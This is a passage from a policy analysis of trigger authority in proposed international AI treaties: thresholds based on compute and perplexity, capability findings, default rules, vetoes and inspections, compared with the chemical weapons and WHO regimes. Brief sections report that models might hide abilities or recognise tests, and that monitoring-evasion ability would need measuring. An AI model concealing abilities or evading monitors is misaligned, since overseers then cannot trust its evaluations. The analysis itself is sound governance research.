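A fixed compute threshold also allows more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume that training efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year, 1.1 × 10²³ after two and 3.7 × 10²² after three to hold capability constant. If the limit stayed at 10²⁴, a developer could after three years build a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, slightly more than Tolga Bilge's treaty would allow even its joint laboratory.

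The answer depends heavily on the rate. After three years, the limit should be 1.25 × 10²³ if the computation needed only halved each year, and 8 × 10²¹ if it fell fivefold each year, which is below the level at which monitoring starts in MIRI's draft. Threefold may now be too low. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus and speaking personally, who thinks efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

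How much this matters depends on who can lower the limit and how soon.

| Who can lower the limit | Longest wait | Growth in what the old limit permits, at threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| A conference that meets once a year | 12 months | 3 times |
| The same conference, if one meeting ends without agreement | 24 months | 9 times |
| A body that reviews the limit every two months | 2 months | 1.2 times |
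| MIRI's Director-General, in an emergency | None | None, but the old limit returns after thirty days unless both governments approve the cut |

The emergency power is mainly useful against sudden jumps in progress. Against steady progress, it is only slightly better than a review every two months. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If researchers made a similar discovery tomorrow, the Director-General could cut the limit from 10²⁴ to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP the same day. If the decision belonged to a conference that had met the week before, the limit would stay at 10²⁴ for almost a year, though any cut the conference then made would last.

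Drafters could write the decline into the treaty, for example by dividing the limit by three every January unless the members vote otherwise. A government that wanted a looser limit would then have to win the vote. But someone would still have to check that three was the right number by testing what models of a given size could do. A compute threshold therefore only postpones the judgement of capability until the next revision.

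The limit also could not keep falling for long. If it fell threefold a year, it would reach 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, and sixteen H100 chips, which need no monitoring under MIRI's draft, can complete a run of that size in about a week. This is one of the main reasons for the draft's research ban.

### One risk report and two readings

Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its own models is the best recent test of whether experts with similar evidence reach the same conclusion. METR reviewed two parts of it.

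*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals nobody intended. The reviewers had only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do that much harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

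An international judge could accept that finding for July's models but could not assume it holds for the next ones, because the main reason for it weakens as models improve. A judge who read only the public version would probably also have been more lenient, because that version omits examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The second review concerned automated AI research, the ability in the ninety-day example. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time the reviewers had seen extensive private data.

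A finding of "plausible" would not settle whether a treaty body should stop a training run. As with an ambiguous test under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the outcome would depend on who had the burden of proof. If the treaty does not assign that burden, whoever makes the finding decides the outcome. The threshold was not fixed either, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for both automated research and novel biological and chemical weapons.

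Better tests would narrow the disagreement, but models are becoming too capable for existing tests to measure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, observes that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of AI research have saturated, meaning that models can hardly score any higher on them. The company still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities.

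METR nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgement on the test results, the trend across earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. This was sensible, but another expert could weigh the same evidence differently. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

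More access to a company's evidence does not necessarily remove the need for judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators found that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it.

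Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because uranium doesn't react to being inspected, although governments may hide it. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes.

### Evidence about biological weapons

Tests for biological weapons have a clearer target, because a novice either can or cannot carry out the laboratory work, but most of the evidence is still indirect. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues summarise, argues that a bad score on the cheap question-and-answer tests is reassuring, but that a model that does well may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon. He suggests starting from evidence that would convince a sceptical government, such as a randomised trial, and working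 backwards to tests that are practical to run.

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial with harmless tasks and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly divided 153 novices into two groups. Both groups worked in a real laboratory between June and August 2025 and could use the internet, but only one could also use AI models. The main measure was the share of each group that completed a core set of tasks, which together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. About 5.2% of the AI group completed them, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference well within the range of chance.

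This trial is much better evidence than a quiz, but an international judge would still have had to do most of the work of interpreting it. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin. An American official could therefore cite the main result to let a model proceed while a Chinese official cited the individual tasks to stop it.

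The trial was also slow. Its results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended, and companies had already replaced the models it tested. In the ninety-day run, a trial that began on day 40 would probably produce results only after training ended. Trials like this could be very useful for checking whether the quicker tests predict anything, but they cannot serve as the trigger for a particular run.

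Anthropic had to make such a judgement in November, when it released Claude Mythos 5.2. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns known weapons, and Anthropic already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached it. The higher one concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden leap in ability.

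If that doubt is right, the finding describes the model tested and gives little assurance about the next one. A judge would then need either a wide margin of safety or frequent tests during training, and both require deciding how much delay to accept. The boundary between the two thresholds is also a matter of opinion, since two biologists could agree on everything a model had done and disagree about whether a modified version of a known pathogen counted as novel.

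### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as a measure in November 2026. It can be calculated without biologists. Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, and perplexity measures how uncertain their predictions are. If a model gives the two tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity on that text is 4, as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

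A computer can calculate the loss without anyone grading an answer. The loss also falls when a developer improves the main phase of training, because the model predicts text better, even if the amount of computation stays the same. A limit based on loss would therefore catch much of the progress that makes a compute threshold outdated.

The OpenAI proposal would have developers stop at agreed levels of loss and other measurements until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Checking whether a model has reached those levels takes little judgement, but somebody has to decide what "well enough" means before developers can resume.

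Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems by practising. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, reproduces some of the figures, which compare the loss of several OpenAI models with an index of overall capability.

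| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have allowed developers to build o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 was more capable. Loss also tracked capability poorly over a longer span of OpenAI's releases. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss.

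In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss by comparing 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models overall. A cap would therefore at most halve the rate of progress, though the margin of error runs from 35% to 75% and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. Halving the rate might be worthwhile, but models would still grow more dangerous under the cap, and somebody would have to decide when to tighten it.

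The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers can shift the score by changing the mix of training material or the format of the test. Companies normally want their models to score well, but under a cap they would want a worse score. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. An inspector would spot that trick at once, but subtler versions would look like ordinary engineering choices, and the inspector would have to judge whether the developer had made them honestly.

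Even honest developers would get numbers that are hard to compare. Models divide text into tokens in different ways, and each company measures loss with its own code, so for now outsiders can compare only how fast the companies' losses fall. The choice of test text is a smaller problem than it first seemed, because Ivanov got much the same result with code, web pages and other material. Critics had objected that OpenAI used only computer code, on which recent models train heavily. An international body could set the text and the method for everyone, but it would have to keep the text secret and replace it regularly, since a developer who knew it could make a model predict it badly.

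The third drawback is that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be the more dangerous way to make progress. Pachocki's suggestion of combining loss with other measurements would help only if those measurements covered reinforcement learning. Kaplan proposes tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are much closer to what people fear, but METR and Anthropic found the evidence on things like the last two hard to interpret. If a model on day 40 passed the limit for one of the three and stayed below the others, the developer, its rivals and their governments could each cite a different measurement.

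### Judgement that others can check

A judgement need not be arbitrary. Courts and drug regulators make difficult ones using agreed methods, which AI testers mostly lack. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the science of losing control of AI is at an early stage, and that companies' claims about it are too vague to verify or disprove. When a model scores well on a test of its alignment, it is hard to tell whether training made the model safer or taught it to pass the test.

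Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict. Other scientists could then reach their own conclusions and see which investigators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. In a treaty, published evidence could partly substitute for a reliable measurement. A Chinese scientist who doubted an American institute's finding could examine the results behind it, and would only need to trust that the institute had not invented them.

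Evidence about dangerous abilities is often also evidence about how to build them. In METR's October assessment of AI research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That was a fair reason, and a government would have a stronger one for withholding details of biological weapons. For the models that matter most, outsiders would therefore often have to accept or reject a judge's finding without seeing the best evidence for it.

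## Who can block or delay a finding

The evidence about a model will often support more than one reading, so a government that dislikes a finding can usually find an expert who disagrees with it. How much that helps the government depends on what happens to the model during the dispute. If a dispute began on day 40 of the ninety-day run and training continued, a host government that wanted the model finished would only have to prolong the dispute for fifty days, even if it eventually lost the argument.

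### What happens while nobody decides

The proposals differ on this default rule, and some of them change it partway through a run.

| If nobody decides | Proposals |
|---|---|
| The run waits | PauseAI's agency, before training; MIRI's draft, before training; MAGIC, if nobody has proved the system safe; OpenAI's evolving limits, at each threshold |
| The run starts or continues | The book version of MIRI's treaty, after thirty days without a reply; MIRI's draft, once training has begun; the compute cap treaty, below its ban; Trager and colleagues; Forethought's project; coordinated pausing, until a model fails a test |
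| The text does not settle it | The Conditional AI Safety Treaty; GUARD, the laboratory in *A Narrow Path*; PauseAI's agency, once training has begun |

A veto has opposite effects in the first two rows, as with GUARD's board. It can stop a dangerous run that needs approval, but it lets one continue if halting it requires states to agree. PauseAI demands that no single country hold a veto, but a veto over approvals would make its own licensing system stricter.

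To illustrate the size of the difference, suppose five states judge each model independently. Each recognises a dangerous model 80% of the time and mistakes a harmless one for dangerous 10% of the time.

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous model goes ahead | Chance that a harmless model is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The run waits, and any of the five can refuse | 0.03% | 41% |
| The run continues unless all five agree to halt it | 67% | 0.001% |
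| A majority of the five decides | 6% | 0.9% |

These figures hold only if every state judges honestly. If the host never objects to its own company's model, the waiting rule works almost as well, because the other four states can still refuse. A dangerous model then gets through 0.16% of the time. That rate rises to 18% under majority voting and to 100% if all five must agree to a halt.

Under the waiting rule, a dishonest rival can stop all training, including harmless training, by refusing every request. Drafters who choose between the two rules are therefore also deciding whether the greater concern is a host that protects its companies or a rival that wants to hold them back.

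### Inspections on short notice

In an existing treaty, governments have already had to make this choice for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site where one government suspects another of cheating. An AI agreement would need them mainly for undeclared sites, such as a hidden cluster of chips.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request an inspection of any place on another member's territory. The Executive Council can cancel the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours, and only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The Council has 41 members, so cancelling takes 31 votes. Neither the member requesting the inspection nor the member to be inspected may take part in the decision. If both have Council seats, 39 members remain, and any nine of them can prevent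 a cancellation by abstaining.

Scher and colleagues modelled the challenge inspections in MIRI's draft on this procedure but reversed the default.

| Matter | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| If the council does nothing | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| Votes | 31 of 41 to cancel | Every member of the council to approve |
| The accused state | Has no vote | Votes if it sits on the council |
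| Time for the council to decide | 12 hours | No limit |
| Choice of inspectors | The Director-General | The accuser and the accused must both approve them |
| Entry to the site | Up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country | Within 24 hours of the council's decision |
| Protection against abuse | The council can consider charging the accuser for the cost | At most 20 inspections a year in each country |

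With the United States and China as the only members of MIRI's council, either could refuse an inspection on its own territory, or protect a friendly country by refusing one there. The threat of detection is not very credible if the suspected country can block the inspection. Scher and colleagues write that without a credible threat of detection, governments may fear that their rivals will try to cheat.

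Under the draft, if a government refused access to a building, inspectors would still be working at the declared data centres, and both governments would keep using satellites, spies and whistleblowers. The refusal would also be some evidence of a violation, although a government might refuse simply because the building held military secrets.

MIRI's draft sets a 24-hour wait before inspectors enter a site, which is shorter than the wait under the convention it is modeled on. The convention's inspectors give at least 12 hours' notice and may then wait 108 hours to enter, a total of five days. In that time, a hidden cluster of 100 H100 chips could complete about 85% of a training run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, the size of the Texas run described earlier. MIRI's draft would also let officials search people and vehicles leaving the site during the 24-hour wait.

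If the draft copied the convention's voting rule, neither the accuser nor the accused could vote in a dispute between the United States and China, and nobody would be left on the council to cancel the inspection. Every request would succeed, and only the limit of twenty a year would prevent abuse. Both governments might still prefer this to a rule under which each must trust the other to admit inspectors.

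### The record of the chemical weapons inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no government had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect. The OPCW keeps inspectors trained for the task, but 51 of its 193 members had not told it where an inspection team could enter their country.

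Trapp and Tang (2021), two of the convention's former technical advisers, suggest several reasons why governments avoid making a request in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*. A request is an open accusation, and some countries regard it as a "measure of last resort". The OPCW had also long preferred to decide by consensus, and governments may have worried about the link to sanctions. When Britain accused Russia over the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, it asked the OPCW to confirm which chemical the attackers had used, but did not use any of the formal procedures in Article IX.

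In April 2018, the United States and two allies bombed Syrian targets within a week of a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma. All three governments could have requested an inspection that Syria had no power to veto, and *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have done so instead. Their choice suggests that states may not try every other remedy before using the protective actions in MIRI's draft.

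The OPCW investigated Syria by other means. Syria had joined the convention in 2013, and when doubts grew the next year, the Director-General negotiated two special missions with the Syrian government. One could establish whether somebody had used chemical weapons but had no mandate to say who. In 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a joint body to identify those responsible. Its mandate would expire unless the Council renewed it, so Russia was able to end the investigation in November 2017 by vetoing the renewal, without having to persuade anyone that the investigators were wrong.

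In June 2018 the OPCW's members, voting under rules that give no member a veto, created their own team to identify attackers. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that the British-led proposal easily won the required two-thirds of votes, and that a later Russian-backed attempt to curb the team failed by 82 votes to 30. In April 2020 the team held the Syrian air force responsible for three attacks in March 2017.

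Turning that result into a decision was harder than starting an inspection would have been. The Council needs two thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, for a decision of substance, so abstentions at this stage helped the accused. In July 2020 the Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to order Syria to declare its remaining weapons. The order would have failed if two of the 29 had abstained. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the full membership suspended its voting rights.

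None of this made Syria give up the weapons. Inspectors found a large undeclared stock only in May 2026, after rebels overthrew President Assad and a new government opened the sites, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

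The OPCW has done much better with governments that cooperate. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* calls the Chemical Weapons Convention one of the most successful disarmament treaties, and notes that the OPCW completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles in 2023. The threat of a challenge inspection may also have deterred some cheating, though nobody can measure that.

Majority voting has worked less well against Russia than against its ally. In 2023 the members voted Russia off the Executive Council for the first time. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2024) partly credits rules that let strong majorities overcome obstruction. But Wasil points out that the OPCW opened no official investigation of Russia after the United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine.

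The unused inspections are a reason for an AI agreement to include testing that does not begin with an accusation. If inspectors examine every large model at fixed intervals, no government has to accuse another before there is evidence. Most of the proposals for declared training runs already work this way. Hidden sites remain a problem because someone has to name them before inspectors can examine them.

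### Emergencies declared by one official

Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) alone decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The Director-General must consult the country where the outbreak began. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General decides after a committee of experts gives its advice. The country can argue its case to the committee but has no veto.

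The committee has no veto either. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox even though nine committee members opposed doing so and six supported it.

This procedure can be very fast or very slow, even in the hands of the same official. Margaret Chan was Director-General during both of these outbreaks:

| Outbreak | First report | Emergency declared | Time taken |
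|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009, from the United States | 25 April 2009 | 7 days |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014, when the WHO announced Guinea's outbreak | 8 August 2014 | 138 days |

In 2014, the months of delay came before anyone convened the committee, and nearly a thousand people died in that time. The committee first met on 6 August and gave its advice the next day. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press show that WHO officials had discussed an emergency declaration in June but worried that it could anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. Chan had also faced accusations of exaggerating the 2009 influenza, which turned out milder than many experts had feared.

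An official who controls when the expert committee meets can delay a finding by not calling a meeting. An AI agreement could prevent this by requiring the committee to meet within a fixed period, such as two days, after a test result above a stated level. The official would still have to make a difficult decision but could not postpone it in this way.

Governments have since amended the regulations to add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a disease that is spreading or likely to spread widely and overwhelm health systems. The change took effect on 19 September 2025, and the Director-General also decides when to declare this level. Two levels might help an AI official who hesitated to announce the worst, because the first warning could bring extra testing and only the second would stop the run. But they would also make it easier for a nervous official to stop at the first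 warning when the second was needed.

The health record probably makes the single-official model look better than it would be for AI. Governments may ignore the recommendations that come with a WHO declaration, yet officials still hesitated to offend Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, three of the poorest countries in the world. A finding that obliged the United States to stop its leading AI company would cost far more and provoke a far stronger government.

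The Director-General in MIRI's draft would need approval from both the United States and China to serve a second term, and so would have a reason not to upset either government. A single, longer term would remove that reason, though both governments would still have to agree on the successor.

### The case for giving strong states a veto

The best argument for vetoes is that powerful states will not join without them. The UN Charter gave five countries a veto in the Security Council largely because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have accepted binding decisions against itself. Scher and colleagues expect countries with large economies or armies to join an AI agreement only if it serves their security and economic interests. An agreement that could stop any model except those of the two leading countries would be flawed, but without them it would cover hardly any of the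 models that matter.

An AI halt would test the great powers' willingness to comply more than the other regimes do. The chemical weapons treaty asked them to give up weapons they had little use for, and health emergencies mostly hurt the country with the outbreak. A halt to frontier training would mainly require the United States and China to give up something each regards as a source of future power. The Trump administration would not accept even the WHO's modest authority. It rejected the amended health regulations in July 2025 and took the United States out of the organisation in January 2026.

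Defenders of vetoes can also argue that strong states tend to get a veto whatever the treaty says. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain.

At the World Trade Organization, a ruling takes effect unless every member votes to reject it or one of the parties appeals. But the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear a case. A government that loses can now stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because there are no judges left to hear the appeal.

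Withholding money can have a similar effect. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warns that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, just as inspectors are making progress in Syria. With a written veto, other governments at least know who holds the power and can limit it to particular decisions.

### The case against

The best argument against a veto over halts is that a state could use it to block every attempt to halt its own model, which is the case the agreement exists to handle. In the Security Council, Russia used its veto to protect an ally. In an AI agreement, the countries with vetoes would also be the ones with the most advanced models, so each would be judging its own companies.

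Such a veto also weakens the reason for joining. The United States and China would each accept limits on their own developers to be sure that the other's were stopping too. If either country can cancel a halt, the other gets only a promise of restraint, which it could have had without an inspectorate.

Strong states might accept some procedures they cannot block. The United States, Russia and China all ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspections no single member can veto. This is only modest evidence about AI, because those states gave up much less and the United States kept a way out through its 1998 law. But it suggests that governments might accept a brief loss of control if the rule bound their rivals equally.

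The length of a halt therefore matters. States that would never let outsiders cancel a model might accept a temporary suspension, such as the thirty-day pause suggested earlier for MIRI's draft, particularly if they kept a veto over new runs. But thirty days is a third of the ninety-day run, so no government would consider this a trivial concession.

The drafters would also have to decide what happens to the suspension on day 31. If it lapses unless the members renew it, the host only has to wait, as Russia did when the mandate of the Syria investigators ran out. If it lasts until the members agree to lift it, a rival can keep the model idle indefinitely by withholding agreement. A neutral panel could decide whether to extend the suspension, if both governments had agreed on the panelists before either knew whose model would be in dispute.

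## What the proposals share and what they leave unassigned

Most published proposals let technical staff test a model and judge the result, but few specify who could reverse that judgement. The table compares nine of them on the five decisions that make up trigger authority. "Not stated" means the text does not assign the decision to anyone. PauseAI's plan represents the proposals for agencies modelled on the IAEA, because it gives agency staff the most power over individual models. The rows for Tolga Bilge's treaty (TAISC) and *A Narrow Path* cover only the main arrangements, so a dash there does not mean the plan leaves the decision unassigned.

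| Proposal | Sets the limit | Measures | Makes the finding | Orders the halt | Can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI (agency) | Treaty for compute; not stated for dangerous capabilities | Agency, with independent testers | Agency | Agency, by refusing approval; not stated once training has begun | Not stated |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | Treaty for compute; technical body for "worrisome" abilities | Technical body | Technical body | Technical body | The United States or China |
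| Scholefield and colleagues (conditional treaty) | Safety institutes | Safety institutes or other public bodies | Safety institutes | Host government | Not stated |
| Miotti (compute cap) | Treaty; a yearly conference reviews it and a future agency adjusts it | Each government | Host government | Host government | Not stated; governments in dispute negotiate |
| Bilge (TAISC) | Treaty | – | – | – | – |
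| Cass-Beggs and colleagues (framework convention) | Council of states | Accredited national bodies, or the agency | Scientific commission, for types of model | Council decides on enforcement; governments carry it out | Council, advised by an adjudicator |
| Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC) | Treaty at first, then MAGIC | MAGIC; national audits elsewhere | MAGIC, but not stated who within it | MAGIC for its own runs; member states elsewhere | Not stated |
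| *A Narrow Path* | The plan bans AI that improves AI | – | National regulators, through licences | National regulators | A tribunal, in disputes |
| OpenAI (evolving limits) | Companies, by agreement | Not stated | Not stated | Each developer, by waiting at the limit | Not stated |

### Who usually decides

Without the two partial rows, seven proposals remain to count. Safety institutes belong to governments but count here as technical staff.

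| Decision | States | Technical staff | Companies | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the first limit | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Measuring | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Finding | 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordering the halt | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Overruling | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

States set the first limit in five of the seven proposals, and in four of those the limit is a number of FLOP, which inspectors can count. States are much less likely to define the dangerous capabilities themselves, and tend to leave that interpretation to staff. PauseAI names nobody to update its list of dangerous capabilities, and MIRI's technical body would have to decide for itself what "worrisome" means.

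In five of the seven proposals, one body both measures and judges. This saves time, and the people who ran a test usually understand it best, but nobody else is responsible for noticing that the test was bad. At the IAEA, inspectors measure and the Board makes the finding. Scher and colleagues modelled their Executive Council on that Board and gave it the power to find that a government has broken the agreement, but they left the finding that a model is dangerous to the technical body.

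Cass-Beggs and colleagues separate the roles most. Their council of states would set acceptable risk levels, a scientific commission would assess the risk of each type of model, and accredited national bodies would audit the companies. The council would therefore vote on risk levels rather than on a particular company's model. But the paper does not specify who would decide a new model's type.

Agreement on testing is even vaguer outside these proposals. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an essay from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes an instinct shared by Chinese, Emirati and European rule-makers that four specific dangers should be tested for "by someone" before release.

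### Whether the sample is fair

Scholefield and colleagues list eleven proposals for international action on AI safety. Nine favour new treaties, new institutions or a coordinated pause, as the texts in the table do. The other two, by Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick and by Huw Roberts and colleagues, argue that new agreements or institutions are not feasible in the near future, and would instead strengthen the existing mixture of UN bodies, summits, standards organisations and safety institutes. Klein and Patrick expect the first results to be nonbinding agreements and declarations of principles. Adding these two proposals would leave more of the table empty, because a declaration of principles contains no trigger.

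*International AI Institutions* (2023), by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, surveys a wider range of proposals for new institutions and sorts them by seven functions: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating policy, enforcing standards, responding to emergencies, joint research and sharing benefits. The nine texts focus heavily on enforcement and joint research, which is reasonable because those functions most need somebody to stop a training run. Emergency response gets less attention than it deserves. Miotti's treaty has governments test plans for halting a run, and MIRI's proposal gives a Director-General emergency powers, but neither creates a separate body for emergencies.

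The nearest thing to a newer review is *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, which compares prominent proposals for cooperation and identifies their limitations.

The sample is weaker on geography, because none of the nine texts comes from a Chinese institution, although most of the proposals would need China's consent. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, published by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, puts the United Nations at the centre. Chinese negotiators might therefore start from a different list of bodies, and the counts above are a better guide to what Western researchers and companies have proposed than to what governments would discuss.

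### Opening an inquiry

Someone has to request a test before anyone can make a finding, and MIRI's draft specifies most fully who can do so. The technical body can ask for checkpoints of a declared run, any member can request an inspection of a suspected secret site, and the Council can also act on the technical body's own analysis.

Employees can also start this process. Article X protects people who report violations or "other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction". It voids contracts that forbid them to speak and has member countries offer them asylum. An engineer on the Texas run described earlier could therefore report an alarming ability even though the run was legal.

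Miotti's proposal would also protect whistleblowers and require developers to share what they learn about dangerous capabilities. But each government undertakes to "investigate credible threats" itself, so it decides whether a report about one of its own companies is credible. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, has institutes test models at intervals the institutes approve, but doesn't let one country demand an earlier test of another's model. Scholefield and colleagues also want companies to report incidents and citizens to be able to, but mainly to build public support before there is a treaty.

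### The standard of proof

MIRI's draft requires "credible information" for a surprise inspection and "credible evidence" for sabotage or an air strike, but only "worrisome" abilities or behaviour for a pause. A lower standard for pausing a run than for bombing a data centre makes sense, but the draft defines none of these terms, so the two governments could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the standard had been met.

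PauseAI's proposal would permit training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if their safety "can be guaranteed". No existing test can guarantee that, so the standard, read literally, is a ban, and the agency would have no findings to make about the most powerful models.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose the most usable rule. Where scientists disagree about a type of AI, they should produce a reasonable range of estimates, and regulators should be guided by the most conservative ones. Suppose the council tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and three teams put a model's risk at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in a million. The model would fail, even though two teams think it safe enough. The developer could change the result only by showing that the highest estimate was unreasonable, which gives it a reason to fund better science. The rule's weakness is that whoever can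 dismiss an estimate as unreasonable can decide the case.

### Deadlines

Scher and colleagues set many deadlines for chips. Governments would have 120 days to register their large clusters, would update the register every 90 days, and would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. But the technical body has no deadline for deciding whether a test result is worrisome or for reconsidering a run it has paused. The American and Chinese inspectors also have no deadline for approving a run.

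A missing deadline does the most harm when the run continues while officials deliberate. Miotti's treaty requires governments to be able to halt dangerous development "swiftly", but a government could take six weeks over a test result from day 40 of the ninety-day run, leaving only eight days, and still say it had acted as swiftly as the evidence allowed. The thirty-day deadline for approvals in the book version of MIRI's treaty protected developers from a slow agency but did not speed up a finding against them.

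### Conflicts and disagreements among testers

A tester may have worked for the developer, own its shares or hope for a job there. The proposals mostly address these conflicts of interest by specifying what kind of organisation does the testing. The conditional treaty prefers public testers for the most sensitive evaluations, and MIRI's draft relies on inspectors from rival governments. These choices reduce some kinds of bias, but a public official can still own shares in the developer.

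Hausenloy and colleagues come closest to a rule for individual staff. MAGIC would consider conflicts of interest when selecting scientists, and would bar those who left from working on similar AI projects elsewhere. The bar would remove the incentive to go easy on a future employer in the field, but it would not make the scientists any stricter with MAGIC's own model.

Scholefield and colleagues describe another option, proposed by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, in which accredited private auditors compete in a "regulatory market". Hadfield and Clark expect this market to encourage innovation, but competition might also reward the auditor that finds the fewest problems, particularly if developers choose their own auditors. The conditional treaty would use accredited private firms only for audits of security and governance, where a lenient auditor would not directly affect the finding about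 a model.

MIRI's draft has a clear rule for disagreements between testers only before training, when either country's inspectors can refuse approval and the stricter judgement therefore prevails. During training, separate American and Chinese verification teams could reach opposite conclusions from the same data, and the draft does not require the technical body to consider either. The framework convention's conservative rule could settle such a dispute, but only if somebody applied it to an individual model. The conditional treaty has no rule for disagreements between testers.

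### Appeals

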